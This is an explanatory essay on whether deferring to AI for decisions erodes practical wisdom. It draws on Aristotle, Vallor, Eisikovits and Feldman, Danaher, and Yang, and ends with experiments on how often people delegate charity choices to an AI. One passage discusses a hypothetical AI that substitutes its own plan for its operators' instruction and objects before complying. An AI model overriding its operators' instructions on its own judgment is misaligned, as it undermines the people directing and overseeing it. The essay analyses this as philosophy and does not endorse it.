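# Does relying on AI for decisions weaken practical wisdom, and how often do people defer to it?

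## What practical wisdom and deference are

Practical wisdom, which the Greeks called *phronesis*, is the ability, gained through experience, to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well what to do. Aristotle gave the classic account of it in the *Nicomachean Ethics* around 350 BC, and philosophers still start from it. Some have recently begun to ask what happens to this ability when people turn to artificial intelligence for decisions, using chatbots that will answer almost any question about what to do or software that makes the decision outright. The worry is that judgment develops through use, so people who defer to AI will come to judge worse. Whether they will depends partly on what practical wisdom is and partly on how often people defer to AI, and deferring can mean several quite different things.

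### Five ways an AI can enter a decision

An accountant notices that a colleague has been claiming expenses for trips he never took. The sums are small, he is going through a divorce, and he once covered for her when she was ill, but the firm's rules require staff to report false claims. She asks a chatbot what to do.

She may ask the chatbot only for facts, such as how the law protects people who report fraud, or whether the firm accepts anonymous reports. She is then consulting it, and she decides what to do entirely by herself. Or she may describe the whole situation and ask for a view. Suppose the answer is that she should speak to the colleague first. She weighs the risk that a warning would give him time to alter his records against the chance that he will confess, and then decides. She is heeding the advice, which means that she considers it carefully but still makes the judgment herself,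 and she may well do exactly what the chatbot recommended.

She defers if she adopts the chatbot's judgment because it is the chatbot's, in place of her own reasons. If someone later asked why she had gone to the colleague first, she could say little except that the chatbot thought it best. Her colleague would notice no difference, since the conversation in his office would go the same way whether she had heeded the chatbot or deferred to it, and this is a large part of why deference is hard to count.

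Delegation means handing a decision or action to an AI system. She might tell an AI agent, a program that can do things like send email, to deal with the matter, and it might write to the compliance office in her name. People can delegate an action without deferring to the AI's judgment. If she had already decided to report him and only wanted the agent to fill in the form, the judgment was hers. Aristotle allows for this when he counts what our friends can do for us as within our own power, because the action still starts with us.

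Or the firm may run software that screens every expense claim and opens investigations automatically. The accountant never faces the question, and neither does the compliance officer who used to choose which cases to pursue. This is replacement, an institution's use of AI for decisions that its staff used to make, whether or not any individual chose to defer. It needs its own name because the compliance officer can lose years of practice without ever having asked a chatbot anything, and a survey of how often people follow AI advice would not count it.

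### Aristotle's account

Aristotle starts with the people we credit with practical wisdom, who deliberate well about the good life in general and not just one part of it, such as health. He then distinguishes practical wisdom from scientific knowledge and craft. Scientific knowledge covers things that can be proved and could not be otherwise, so nobody deliberates about them. Craft, which he calls "art", is about making things, so a builder's work is good if the house is good, whereas acting well has no product beyond itself. He adds that a craftsman who errs on purpose is better at the craft than one who errs by accident, but a person who does wrong on purpose shows less practical wisdom than one who does it by accident.

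Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. The accountant can easily grasp the general rule that one should report fraud, but she also has to see whether this is fraud or confusion, and how much his kindness to her should count. Aristotle compares this ability to perception and thinks it comes from experience, which is why he says that young people can be mathematicians but not practically wise.

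Practical wisdom also requires good character. Cleverness is the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. If the accountant wants her colleague's job, she may reason flawlessly that reporting him is the way to get it, but she would only be showing cleverness. Practical wisdom requires a good end, and Aristotle holds that vice distorts people's view of which ends are good. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

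Aristotle says that intellectual virtues, including practical wisdom, come mainly from teaching, and so need experience and time. Virtues of character come from habit. People become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Habit therefore affects practical wisdom indirectly. What people repeatedly do forms their character, their character determines what they aim at, and practical wisdom depends on aiming at the right things. The practice also has to be good, since people who build badly become bad builders.

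Doing the right thing is not enough either. A person can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or "at the suggestion of another", without being a grammarian. Aristotle sets a higher standard for virtue, which requires a person to know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. He also denies that someone who reaches the right action through false reasoning has deliberated well. By this standard, an accountant who defers to a chatbot and gets the right answer has done a just act, but not as a just person would do it. But learners have to do just acts before they are just, presumably under somebody's direction, so following guidance can hardly be bad for everyone at every stage.

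Aristotle considers the objection that we could simply obey people who have practical wisdom, just as we follow a doctor's instructions to be healthy without studying medicine ourselves. He replies that practical wisdom is worth having for its own sake, as the excellence of a part of the soul, even if it produced nothing. He adds that being good means choosing good acts for themselves, and obeying someone does not make us choose that way. Neither reply depends on obedient people acting worse, so his case for having practical wisdom of one's own would still hold if we had a perfectly reliable adviser.

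Aristotle still sees a place for advice. He observes that we consult others on important questions because we do not trust ourselves to decide alone. He recommends listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say, and he quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranked the person who knows for himself highest, the person who listens to good counsel next, and the person who does neither as useless. He uses a separate term, "understanding", for the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. He says we use understanding only to judge, and practical wisdom to determine what must be done. A person who carefully weighs a chatbot's advice is using understanding in this sense, and she also uses practical wisdom if she then decides what to do.

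Aristotle gives only limited support to the worry that relying on AI makes people lose practical wisdom. He says that people can forget ordinary reasoned knowledge but not practical wisdom. The danger he mentions is that pleasure and pain can corrupt a person's sense of what is worth doing. Elsewhere, though, he suggests that good people do not forget virtuous activities because they spend their lives in them so continuously. If constant exercise is what makes practical wisdom last, then people who exercise it far less lose that protection, though Aristotle does not draw this inference himself. He is much clearer that practical wisdom will not form without experience than that a wise adult will lose it through disuse. His account therefore gives more reason to worry about a twenty-year-old who takes every decision to a chatbot than about a sixty-year-old who does the same.

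### Modern definitions

Philosophers today mostly agree with Aristotle that wisdom is about living well, but they disagree about what the wise person has. In *Wisdom*, Grimm (2014) argues that wisdom is knowledge of how to live well, which requires knowing three things: what is good or important for well-being, where one stands relative to those goods, and a strategy for obtaining them.

People learn what is important largely through experience. Someone who thinks that losing his job would be about the worst thing that could happen may lose it, struggle through, and realize that losing his friends or his integrity would have been worse. People also need to know where they stand in relation to what matters. Grimm's example is Smith, who rightly believes that a loving marriage matters but is still a fool, because he wrongly believes that he has one while his own selfishness wears it away. Someone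 could also know what matters and how far he is from it but not how to get closer, so wisdom requires strategy too, such as the Stoics' advice not to desire what one cannot control.

Wisdom of this kind comes in degrees, so people could lose only some of it, and the three kinds of knowledge would probably not decline equally. A person who gets all her strategies from a chatbot might still know what matters to her. Knowledge of one's own standing seems harder to get from a chatbot, because if Smith asked one about his marriage, he would give it his own flattering version. Grimm thinks that wisdom has a place only where there is real uncertainty about what is important or how to achieve it, and that the more a formula can decide a question, the less wisdom is involved. So if software really could settle some kinds of decisions, people who stopped making them would not be less wise for that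 reason, although they might lack practice when they faced other decisions.

Cheng-hung Tsai, a philosopher at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, asks for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) gives a version of Tsai's definition from 2022 with three conditions; a later version has four. A wise person, on the later version:

1. knows that "overall attitude success" (roughly, one's desires, aims and other attitudes succeeding on the whole) contributes to well-being or constitutes it;
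2. knows the best means of achieving well-being;
3. reliably succeeds at acting and living well, in the light of that knowledge;
4. knows why he or she succeeds.

A person could live well for years by doing whatever an excellent machine recommends. She would succeed with little guidance from her own knowledge, and if asked why her life was going well, she could only point to the machine. If Tsai is right, people could lose wisdom while their lives still looked fine from the outside, and a study that checked only the quality of their decisions would not detect the loss.

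Some other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by defining wisdom as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their reason: a person might learn true beliefs about how to live from someone else and still be neither wise nor good at advising others. In ethics, the corresponding idea is moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong, not just knowing that it is.

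Tsai is also one of the philosophers who treat practical wisdom as a kind of skill, in his case skill in living well. Jason Swartwood, another of them, compares the wise person to an expert decision-maker in a field like firefighting, who combines quick intuition with deliberation. The worry about AI is most straightforward on this view. Skills tend to fade when people stop using them, so if wisdom is a skill, it should fade too. Loss of skill in moral judgment through lack of practice is called moral deskilling.

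One difficulty for the skill view is that people develop skills through feedback, and it is hard to find out whether one got a moral question right. Matt Stichter, who defends the view, has discussed this problem. A firefighter sees whether the fire goes out, but the accountant may never learn whether she should have reported her colleague. If people get such poor feedback on moral decisions, then decades of making their own may teach them less than the comparison with firefighters suggests, and they would lose correspondingly less by giving up some of those decisions. Tsai grants that skill and wisdom differ in another respect, since a wise person has to think about ends, while nobody expects a person with a practical skill to deliberate about what the skill is for.

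### The dispute

Critics of handing decisions to AI argue that as it takes over more of the occasions on which people used to weigh particulars and decide, people will have fewer chances to become wise or stay so. Yang (2026), however, argues in *Against Moral Deference* that artificial moral agents, meaning systems that could choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations without human direction, need not undermine practical wisdom. For individual users, the critics' concern depends on frequent deference, whichever definition above is used, because an accountant who defers once has missed one occasion out of thousands. Frequency also comes up in a separate philosophical debate about moral testimony, or forming moral beliefs on someone else's word. Covaci's (2019) doctoral thesis, also titled *Against Moral Deference*, argues specifically against recurrent deference.

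Anyone judging the dispute has to answer several questions in the right order, because counting deference is useless without first defining it.

1. Does the critics' argument need individuals to defer often, or would replacement by institutions be enough to make it work?
2. What would show that a person deferred to an AI system, when someone who heeded its advice might have done exactly the same thing?
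3. How often do people defer, in ordinary use of chatbots, in experiments and at work, and on what sort of question?
4. Does that amount of deference weaken judgment? Answering this takes some way of measuring judgment, and Swartwood doubts that psychologists' existing tests of wisdom measure what philosophers mean by the word.
5. If deferring does weaken judgment somewhat, when do better decisions make up for the loss, and can people get the benefit of the advice while still deciding for themselves?

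## The argument that AI erodes practical wisdom

In *AI and Phronesis* (2022), Eisikovits and Feldman argue that AI will gradually erode people's capacity for practical judgment, because people will stop making the decisions through which they learn to judge. This concern is separate from the more familiar complaint that automated decisions are biased. People can find and correct bias in software, they argue, and algorithms may eventually treat people more fairly than human officials do, but people would still lose the practice of making those decisions.

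They do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People flourish largely by exercising practical judgment, which means weighing the particulars of a situation and deciding well.
2. People acquire and keep the ability to judge by judging repeatedly.
3. AI is taking over many of the decisions that used to give people this practice.
4. People will not find enough practice elsewhere to make up for it.
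5. So people will exercise their judgment less, and to that extent they will flourish less.
6. Their ability to judge will also decline.

Eisikovits and Feldman leave premise 4 mostly implicit and defend it only when they answer objections. Their conclusions do not follow without it, because someone who stops deciding on loans at work and starts coaching a children's football team may use as much judgment as before.

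Eisikovits and Feldman give the everyday example of a phone call from the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, which is raising money for the orphans of police officers. To decide how much to give, a person has to judge quickly whether the caller's information is reliable, what other bills she has this month, how much she has already given to charity, and how this cause compares with others. She has to avoid both the stinginess of giving nothing and the lavishness of bankrupting herself. Eisikovits and Feldman follow Aristotle in holding that people become generous by making such judgments as a generous person would. An app that divided up her donations every month might well choose better causes, but she would learn nothing about generosity from it.

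Hiring, lending and sentencing also require people to weigh particulars, and Eisikovits and Feldman think machine learning is well suited to taking over these decisions. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the weight it gives to each feature of a case, which resembles what Aristotle's learner does. They conclude only that the software can do this work, not that it becomes virtuous.

### Does flourishing depend on judging?

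Premise 1 comes from Aristotle's "function argument". He argues that just as a good shoe does well what shoes are for, a good human life consists in doing well what human beings are for, which he thinks is reasoning. Eisikovits and Feldman admit that philosophers have good reasons to doubt this. Carpenters have a function, but it does not follow that human beings as such have one, and the early utilitarians thought happiness was a matter of pleasure. Eisikovits and Feldman therefore rely on the weaker claim that people are creatures who make judgments, and that the judgments they make over the years shape their character.

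The weaker claim is enough to support premise 2, which concerns only the link between practice and ability, but it gives less support to premise 1. If human beings have no function, the value of judging must come from something else. Eisikovits and Feldman suggest that the ability to judge is a large part of what people value about themselves. That is probably true of many people and many decisions, but a manager who dreads choosing whom to lay off might be relieved not to make that decision.

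### Losing the ability and no longer using it

The two conclusions describe different harms. Suppose a bank's software takes over a loan officer's decisions, and after some years she can no longer tell a good applicant from a bad one. This harm is developmental, since she has lost an ability. If she could still judge applicants as well as ever but was no longer asked to, she would suffer a constitutive harm, if exercising judgment is part of what a good life consists in. This second harm fits Aristotle's view that flourishing is an activity, which he illustrates with the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete and not to the strongest people present.

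Eisikovits and Feldman's main example illustrates the constitutive harm, although they do not draw the distinction in these terms. Forer describes the case in *Justice by the numbers*. In 1984, as a judge in Pennsylvania, she sentenced Michael, a 24-year-old who had used a toy gun to rob a taxi driver and his passenger of $50. It was his first offense, and he had recently lost his job and could not support his wife and small daughter. The prosecutor asked for five years in prison, the mandatory minimum for a robbery on public transportation. Forer held that the mandatory law was unconstitutional and turned to the state's sentencing guidelines, which set a minimum of 24 months but let judges depart from it if they explained their reasons in writing. She did so in a long opinion and sentenced him to eleven and a half months in the county jail, with permission to work outside during the day,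 followed by two years' probation on condition that he repay the $50.

Michael served his sentence, found steady work and paid the money back. Then in 1986 the state supreme court ordered Forer to resentence him to at least five years. Eisikovits and Feldman write that she imposed the sentence and resigned, because the work had lost its meaning once she could no longer use her judgment. They call this being "demoralized", and they expect the same to happen to officials when algorithms take over their decisions.

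Forer lost the chance to use her judgment, but nothing in the story suggests that it had become worse. She also did not defer to anyone, since she thought the five-year sentence was wrong.

The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. Eisikovits and Feldman liken algorithms to sentencing guidelines, but Forer could depart from the guidelines, and did. The mandatory law took the decision away from her, so her case is much closer to software that officials cannot override than to software that makes recommendations. She also had reason to be unhappy about the outcome, since Michael had already served his time and gone straight but now faced five years in prison. To find out whether losing the decision is bad in itself, one would have to imagine software that gave Michael the same eleven and a half months that she did. Eisikovits and Feldman may be right that an official could find even a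 fair and successful system demoralizing, but Forer's resignation is not evidence for it.

Eisikovits and Feldman consider an objection that they call important and powerful. If software treats people more fairly, surely the people whom human officials used to misjudge matter more than the officials' opportunities to practice. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that people do not care only about outcomes, so society should at least discuss whether fairer decisions are worth the loss. This reply shows that something is lost, but not that the loss is large enough to matter. The loss and the benefit also fall on different people. A loan officer who keeps her discretion gets to exercise her judgment, but an applicant whom she wrongly turns down goes without a loan, and it would be strange to tell him that her flourishing made up for it. The constitutive harm alone does not seem to answer the objection,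 but the developmental harm might, if people who lose the ability to judge can no longer notice when the software is wrong.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor had already made an argument of this kind. She took the idea of deskilling from the sociology of work, where it described what happened to machinists when factories automated their craft, and applied it to morality. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) makes the argument about war, and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015) extends it to social media and to robots that care for the sick and elderly. Vallor thinks virtue requires moral skill but also something more, because a person can know how to act well and not bother. Wong (2019) explains in *Rituals and Machines* that, in Vallor's view, a technology puts moral skills at risk if it gives people less practice or keeps them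 from getting appropriate feedback.

If an army lets autonomous weapons choose their targets, it could keep a human supervisor who can veto each attack. Vallor points out that the supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to decide, and may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines at once. Even with more time, the supervisor would not be qualified to overrule the weapons, because doing so wisely takes experience in choosing targets, and soldiers in this army no longer choose them. Vallor doubts that ethics textbooks or simulations could replace that experience.

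This is a better answer to the objection about fairness, because it concerns the people affected by the decisions as well as the person who has stopped judging. Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, compares the problem to flying. He writes that airlines could automate a whole flight, but they use the autopilot for the uneventful parts and leave takeoff and landing to the pilots, who would otherwise lose the skills they need if the autopilot failed. But this answer is limited, because people need to overrule better software less often, and a bank could keep a few people in practice without leaving every decision to its staff.

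Vallor has another reply that does not depend on machines making mistakes. She thinks we would be right to regret humans losing the ability to make beautiful and useful things by hand, even if machines made them equally well, and that losing moral skill would be much worse. This resembles Eisikovits and Feldman's view that judgment is valuable in itself, and it will persuade roughly the same people.

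Eisikovits and Feldman write that AI is "inevitably" bringing about a world with fewer occasions for practical judgment. Vallor is less pessimistic and treats it as an empirical question whether a given technology deskills its users. She observes that computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Technology could also improve people's moral skills. Soldiers, for example, might use AI to get better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or to learn whether their habits meet the standards of restraint they are supposed to uphold. Vallor suggests limiting automation to decisions that people consistently make very badly.

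The 2015 paper makes the same allowance for care robots. A nurse learns to care for patients by talking to them, touching them and finding out what comforts them, so she could not learn this way if a robot did it all for her. But as Wong reports, Vallor accepts robots that only relieve carers of exhausting tasks, perhaps heavy lifting, and leave them more energy for the patients. She doubts that the market is pushing in this direction. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor (2017) describes helping human wisdom to grow as AI's "only acceptable use". On her account, premise 3 is true of only some uses of AI.

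### People who never learn

Ess (2025), an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, distinguishes deskilling from what he calls "no-skilling", in which people never get the opportunity to acquire a skill. He expects AI to replace human judges, including referees in sport and civil servants who decide who qualifies for benefits. A civil servant who has decided benefit claims for twenty years may get rusty when software takes over, while a recruit who joins the following year may never learn how to decide them. Ess sees the same problem in students who have ChatGPT summarize their reading and write their essays, because interpreting a text is a form of judgment.

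No-skilling fits Aristotle's account of experience better than deskilling does, but it would be harder to detect. Researchers might find that the experienced civil servant had declined by testing her before and after the software arrived. The recruit would show no decline, so they would have to compare her with recruits who had learned the job without the software.

Ess is very confident in these predictions, writing that using AI in place of our own judgment will "manifestly" lead to deskilling. But his short essay is a forecast, written in answer to a question about how AI might change people by 2035, and it includes no measurements of judgment. Studies of people who rely on AI are needed to show whether their skills fade or fail to form.

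### Does the loss spread from work to private life?

Most of the decisions Eisikovits and Feldman discuss are made at work, and few people make sentencing or lending decisions anywhere else, so they need a reason to think the loss matters outside work. They argue that the ability to weigh particulars depends on having enough occasions to use it, so removing some of those occasions may weaken the ability generally. A loan officer who no longer considers applicants' circumstances might get worse at deciding whether to lend money to her brother. They say this general weakening may well happen, but they cite no evidence that it does.

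Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, gives a reason for doubt, although his target is Vallor. One of Vallor's examples of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between US soldiers and fleeing civilians during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Hovd agrees that Thompson acted heroically but asks where he learned to do so. Thompson came from a family in Georgia that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd concludes that a reasonably good person brings a lifetime of moral experience to a new situation and does not have to build a new character for it. Soldiers who spend less time on the battlefield would still have that experience.

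Hovd's objection and the spillover claim both depend on the assumption that judgment transfers from one part of life to another. If it does, it should transfer in both directions. Practice at the bank would help the loan officer at home, and practice with her children, friends and neighbors would help maintain the judgment she once used at the bank. If judgment does not transfer, losing it at the bank would not weaken it elsewhere. Either way, automating her work would not be enough to ruin her judgment in general unless work had supplied most of her practice.

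Relying on AI for decisions at work may weaken some people's practical wisdom. A judge or a manager regularly has to be fair to strangers whose interests conflict, which family life rarely demands. Eisikovits and Feldman say that we make many of our judgments at work, but they do not estimate how many, or how much practice a person needs.

Hovd locates the danger in institutions. He thinks new technology is more likely to affect soldiers by changing what they can do within the institution than by spoiling their characters. Similarly, when American college basketball banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, allegedly because one player, Lew Alcindor, was too good at it, Alcindor kept his abilities but could do less with them. Hovd also thinks it is largely unproblematic, from the institution's point of view, if ethical knowledge moves from professionals' heads into well-designed systems, as long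 as the institution does not lose it. Eisikovits and Feldman could not agree, because they care about the professional's own life as well as the quality of the institution's decisions, and a hospital or court could go on behaving well while the people in it had less and less to judge.

### Other places to practice

Defenders of automation often say it will free people for more interesting work. For example, a loan officer who no longer approves routine applications could help set the bank's lending policy. Eisikovits and Feldman answer that not everyone can become a strategist, especially when companies buy AI to do the same work with fewer people. They cite estimates that automation will eliminate a third or more of existing jobs within a generation.

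This is a good reply to the claim that everybody will be promoted. It does not show that people who lose their jobs will make fewer judgments, since a former claims clerk who becomes a care worker may face more moral decisions. The idea of no-skilling suggests a stronger reply, that people learn to make difficult decisions by first making easier ones. If software does the junior work, the people who later move into senior jobs will be unprepared for them.

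Others say that people who work less will have more time to develop their judgment in family life, hobbies and art. Eisikovits and Feldman call this a potent objection, but reply that it sets hypothetical future benefits against losses that are already happening. They add that it depends on the optimistic assumptions that governments will make a life of leisure affordable and that people will use it actively. But they have not measured the losses, so those are partly a prediction too. People can also practice judgment at home while they still work, as parents do every day when they decide whether to be strict or let something go. The objection is stronger than Eisikovits and Feldman allow, unless AI takes over private decisions as well.

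Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, argues that relying on AI will weaken practical wisdom. In his terms, a moral agent takes responsibility for what he does and pursues his own moral goals, while a moral patient is someone to whom good or bad things happen. Human beings are both. Danaher fears that we will become passive recipients of the benefits machines provide. He compares agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise, though he does not think AI can take away our status as agents. He is concerned with people's willingness to act as well as their ability, since someone with excellent judgment could stop seeing any point in using it.

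Danaher says that if cars drive themselves, people can exercise their agency elsewhere, and might even exercise more of it overall. The problem arises when people lose every major outlet for their agency, and he sees this happening at work, in government and in private life. He expects machines to do many people's jobs. He also expects officials to follow algorithms that they cannot understand or challenge, so that a civil servant who refuses someone's welfare claim because the system flagged it as possible fraud is little more than a "rubber stamp". In private life, he expects AI assistants to make more of people's choices for them, as apps already do when they match people with partners and push them to exercise.

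In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that Danaher has shown only that people will be tempted to rely on AI assistants too much, not that most will give in. Chan cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experience you wanted for the rest of your life. Many people say they would not plug in, because they want to live their own lives and actually be a certain kind of person. Chan expects many people to refuse to hand their personal lives to an AI assistant for the same reasons.

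Chan is right that Danaher has to supply the evidence, but the experience machine does little to show what that evidence would be. Plugging in is one enormous decision with obvious stakes, whereas people come to rely on an assistant through thousands of small decisions, and no one ever asks them to give up running their own lives. Chan accepts that people may succumb despite their intentions.

### Where frequency matters

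The argument depends on frequency at premise 3, because AI has to remove enough occasions for judgment to make a difference. In private life, this mostly happens when people choose to give decisions up. The person who gets the charity call doesn't have to ask a chatbot how much to donate, so she loses practice only if she often defers to it or delegates such decisions to it. At work, an employer can give AI the decisions its staff used to make, so staff can lose practice even if they never defer to it.

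Most of Eisikovits and Feldman's examples involve AI replacing human decisions at work, including hiring, firing, lending, sentencing and deciding where to send the police. If people hardly ever defer to chatbots on moral questions, that is strong evidence against Danaher's prediction about private life. It also makes spillover somewhat less worrying, because people who make their own decisions at home still get practice, but it isn't evidence against the examples from work.

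Counting automated decisions would not be enough to measure how often AI replaces human judgment. A bank that automated nine-tenths of its loan decisions and sent the difficult tenth to experienced staff might replace very little of their judgment. New staff could fare worse if they would have learned on the easy cases.

The difference also affects what individuals can do about moral deskilling. Wong objects to treating it as a matter of people's choices about which technology to use, since this blames them for conditions they do not control. Someone worried about deferring to a chatbot can ask it fewer questions or think about its answers more carefully, but a loan officer whose decisions are now made by an AI system cannot get them back that way.

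## The reply that responsibility will keep deference rare

Eisikovits and Feldman's argument works in private life only if people often let AI decide for them. Yang doubts they will. He was a fourth-year undergraduate at Vanderbilt University when *Dianoia*, Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, published his paper in April 2026. For the sake of argument, he imagines an artificial moral agent that has no technical faults and may make better ethical decisions than people do, so that people would be tempted to defer to it. He still expects deference to stay limited, because such a system could not be responsible for its decisions. Its users would have to answer for them, which would give them a strong incentive to keep thinking.

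### Why a machine could not be responsible

Yang takes two conditions for responsibility from Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that it was up to the agent whether to act, and the epistemic condition requires that the agent knew what he was doing.

Aristotle distinguishes acting voluntarily from choosing. Children and animals act voluntarily, because the impulse comes from within them, but choosing also involves deliberating about how to reach some end. Yang thinks a sufficiently advanced machine could choose in this sense and so meet the control condition. He imagines one coordinating the response to an environmental crisis. Its operators tell it to reduce current carbon emissions, but it judges that investing in clean-energy research would do more good and proposes that instead.

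Someone might object that the machine's designers fixed its ultimate goal. Yang replies that people do not choose theirs either, since on Aristotle's account everyone wishes for happiness and deliberates only about how to achieve it. He also denies that the machine would need the power to refuse orders. When other people coerce us, we conclude only that we lacked control on that occasion. If a machine objected to an instruction and suggested alternatives, but its operators insisted, it would have the same excuse.

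The epistemic condition is harder to meet. Aristotle lists the particulars someone might not know: who is acting, what he is doing, to whom or what, with what instrument, for what result and in what manner. A machine could presumably know all of these, but Yang thinks a responsible agent must also perceive what matters morally, which takes feeling. We recognize that someone's suffering matters partly because it can pain us, and we form our characters partly by feeling pleasure in good actions and shame at bad ones. A firefighting robot might put a high value on saving lives and act accordingly, but it would not know what it is like to love someone or to have a family waiting at home. Engineers could adjust its behavior with rewards, but Yang thinks this would only look like moral learning.

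Aristotle supports Yang less than Yang suggests. Ignorance of the particulars can excuse a person, but Aristotle says that ignorance of what one ought to do is no excuse and makes people bad. A machine that knew every particular but could not see why any of them mattered would therefore seem more like a vicious person than an innocent one. Yang could avoid this problem by saying that a thing with no feelings is neither virtuous nor vicious, so praise and blame do not apply to it.

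Yang's argument also covers only machines that are not conscious. He cites an estimate of at least a 0.1% chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030, and he allows that artificial moral agents may have to be conscious. If so, he would lose his reason for denying that they can be responsible.

Yang adds that blame and punishment would not work on a machine. We punish people partly to make them suffer for what they did, and partly to show victims that someone recognizes the wrong and will answer for it. Operators could shut a machine down or change its goals, which might prevent more harm, but the machine would not suffer and the victim would get no real acknowledgment. Yang compares this to kicking a rock that has rolled downhill and injured someone. Companies feel nothing either, and we still fine and sue them, but he thinks this makes sense only because people eventually bear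 the cost.

### Who answers for the decision instead?

Even if the machine is not responsible, its user may not be either. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that sometimes nobody is. We normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. But a machine can learn to behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and Matthias thinks we cannot then hold them responsible. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he goes further and argues that people cannot supervise some of these machines at all, because the machines have wider senses, faster processing and perfect memory.

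Yang mentions responsibility gaps, but as a risk of pretending that machines can be responsible. The gap that Matthias describes arises instead because people lack control over the machine and knowledge of what it will do, and control and knowledge are the two conditions that Yang himself uses. If a machine does something that its user could neither foresee nor prevent, the user seems to have an excuse. Yang expects people to stay involved because they cannot pass their responsibility on. But if Matthias is right, people will have less to answer for as machines become more capable, and so less reason to stay involved.

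Which prediction is more plausible depends on whether the AI gives advice or acts on a person's behalf. Suppose the accountant from the earlier example asks a chatbot whether to report her colleague, and then reports him because it told her to. She controls her action and knows what she is doing. Not knowing why the chatbot recommended it would hardly excuse her, because she could have asked, and Aristotle holds people responsible for ignorance that comes from their own carelessness. She would have a better excuse if she had told an AI agent to look into the expenses and it had called the police without asking her. So Yang's premise that people remain responsible is more plausible when they defer to an AI than when they delegate to one, even though the systems he writes about are defined as acting without real-time human intervention.

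Responsibility can also fall on someone other than the person whose judgment is at stake. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan and a loan officer approves the refusal, the applicant will probably complain to the bank, which may pay compensation without the officer hearing about it. The bank has then answered for the decision, but the officer has no more incentive than before to think about the next one.

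### How reliable would the machine have to be?

Yang also gives a reason for keeping people in charge that does not depend on responsibility. Ethical decisions usually involve a series of judgments, such as understanding the situation, identifying what matters and weighing the alternatives, and small chances of error add up. If a machine gets each judgment right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* right with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% accuracy per judgment, that is about 77% for five judgments and 60% for ten. Yang concludes that the machine would need to be about 99.99% accurate, which may never be possible.

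| Accuracy of each judgment | Chance that all 5 are right | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

The arithmetic is right, but 99.99% is a very strict standard. A machine that was right 99.5% of the time would get all ten judgments right in about 95% of cases.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and they may well not be. A machine that gets a situation wrong at the start will probably make several later errors in the same case. With 95% accuracy on each of ten judgments, the chance of getting all ten right could be as high as 95%, if the errors always occurred together, or as low as 50%, if no two errors ever occurred in the same case.

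The calculation also counts a decision as a failure if any step is wrong. But a hospital's machine might slightly misjudge a patient's chance of survival and still recommend giving the organ to the right person. People and machines can also catch an early mistake later. Yang himself lists adjusting to new circumstances as one of the layers of judgment, and people often discover their mistakes by doing so.

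The argument's most important omission is a comparison with people. Someone who is right 90% of the time would get ten independent judgments all right only 35% of the time, so the same reasoning would count more heavily against her than against the machine. The argument therefore cannot show that people should keep authority over a machine that makes better ethical decisions than they do, which is the kind Yang started with. If people and machines make different mistakes, each could catch some of the other's. That is a reason for them to check each other's work, but not for either to have the final say.

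### Being answerable and staying engaged

Even if people remain responsible for their decisions and ought to keep authority over them, they may not do so. Yang writes that accountability "compels us to engage actively", but people often neglect things they are responsible for. For accountability to have this effect, people have to feel answerable, and the feeling has to make them think harder about the decision. It could instead make them want to hand the decision to someone or something else. The accountant may turn to a chatbot because she dreads having to justify herself later and wants to be able to say that she took advice.

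Several experiments bear on which of these happens. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 5,639 participants in total. Participants could direct a $5 donation to a malaria charity, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid the donation for about one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Those who handed it over would never find out which charity got the money.

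In the first experiment, where most participants were students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the other person. Participants who found the decision harder were more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 16.8% of those who found it very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult.

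The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. If Yang is right, people should be less willing to delegate a decision when it has real consequences. Delegation to another person did fall when the donation was real, from 20.7% to 15.9%, but delegation to an AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%. This increase is small, but it is the opposite of what Yang's view implies. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated AI's moral abilities higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into believing that the AI is competent so that they can avoid the decision with a clear conscience. Participants were told nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

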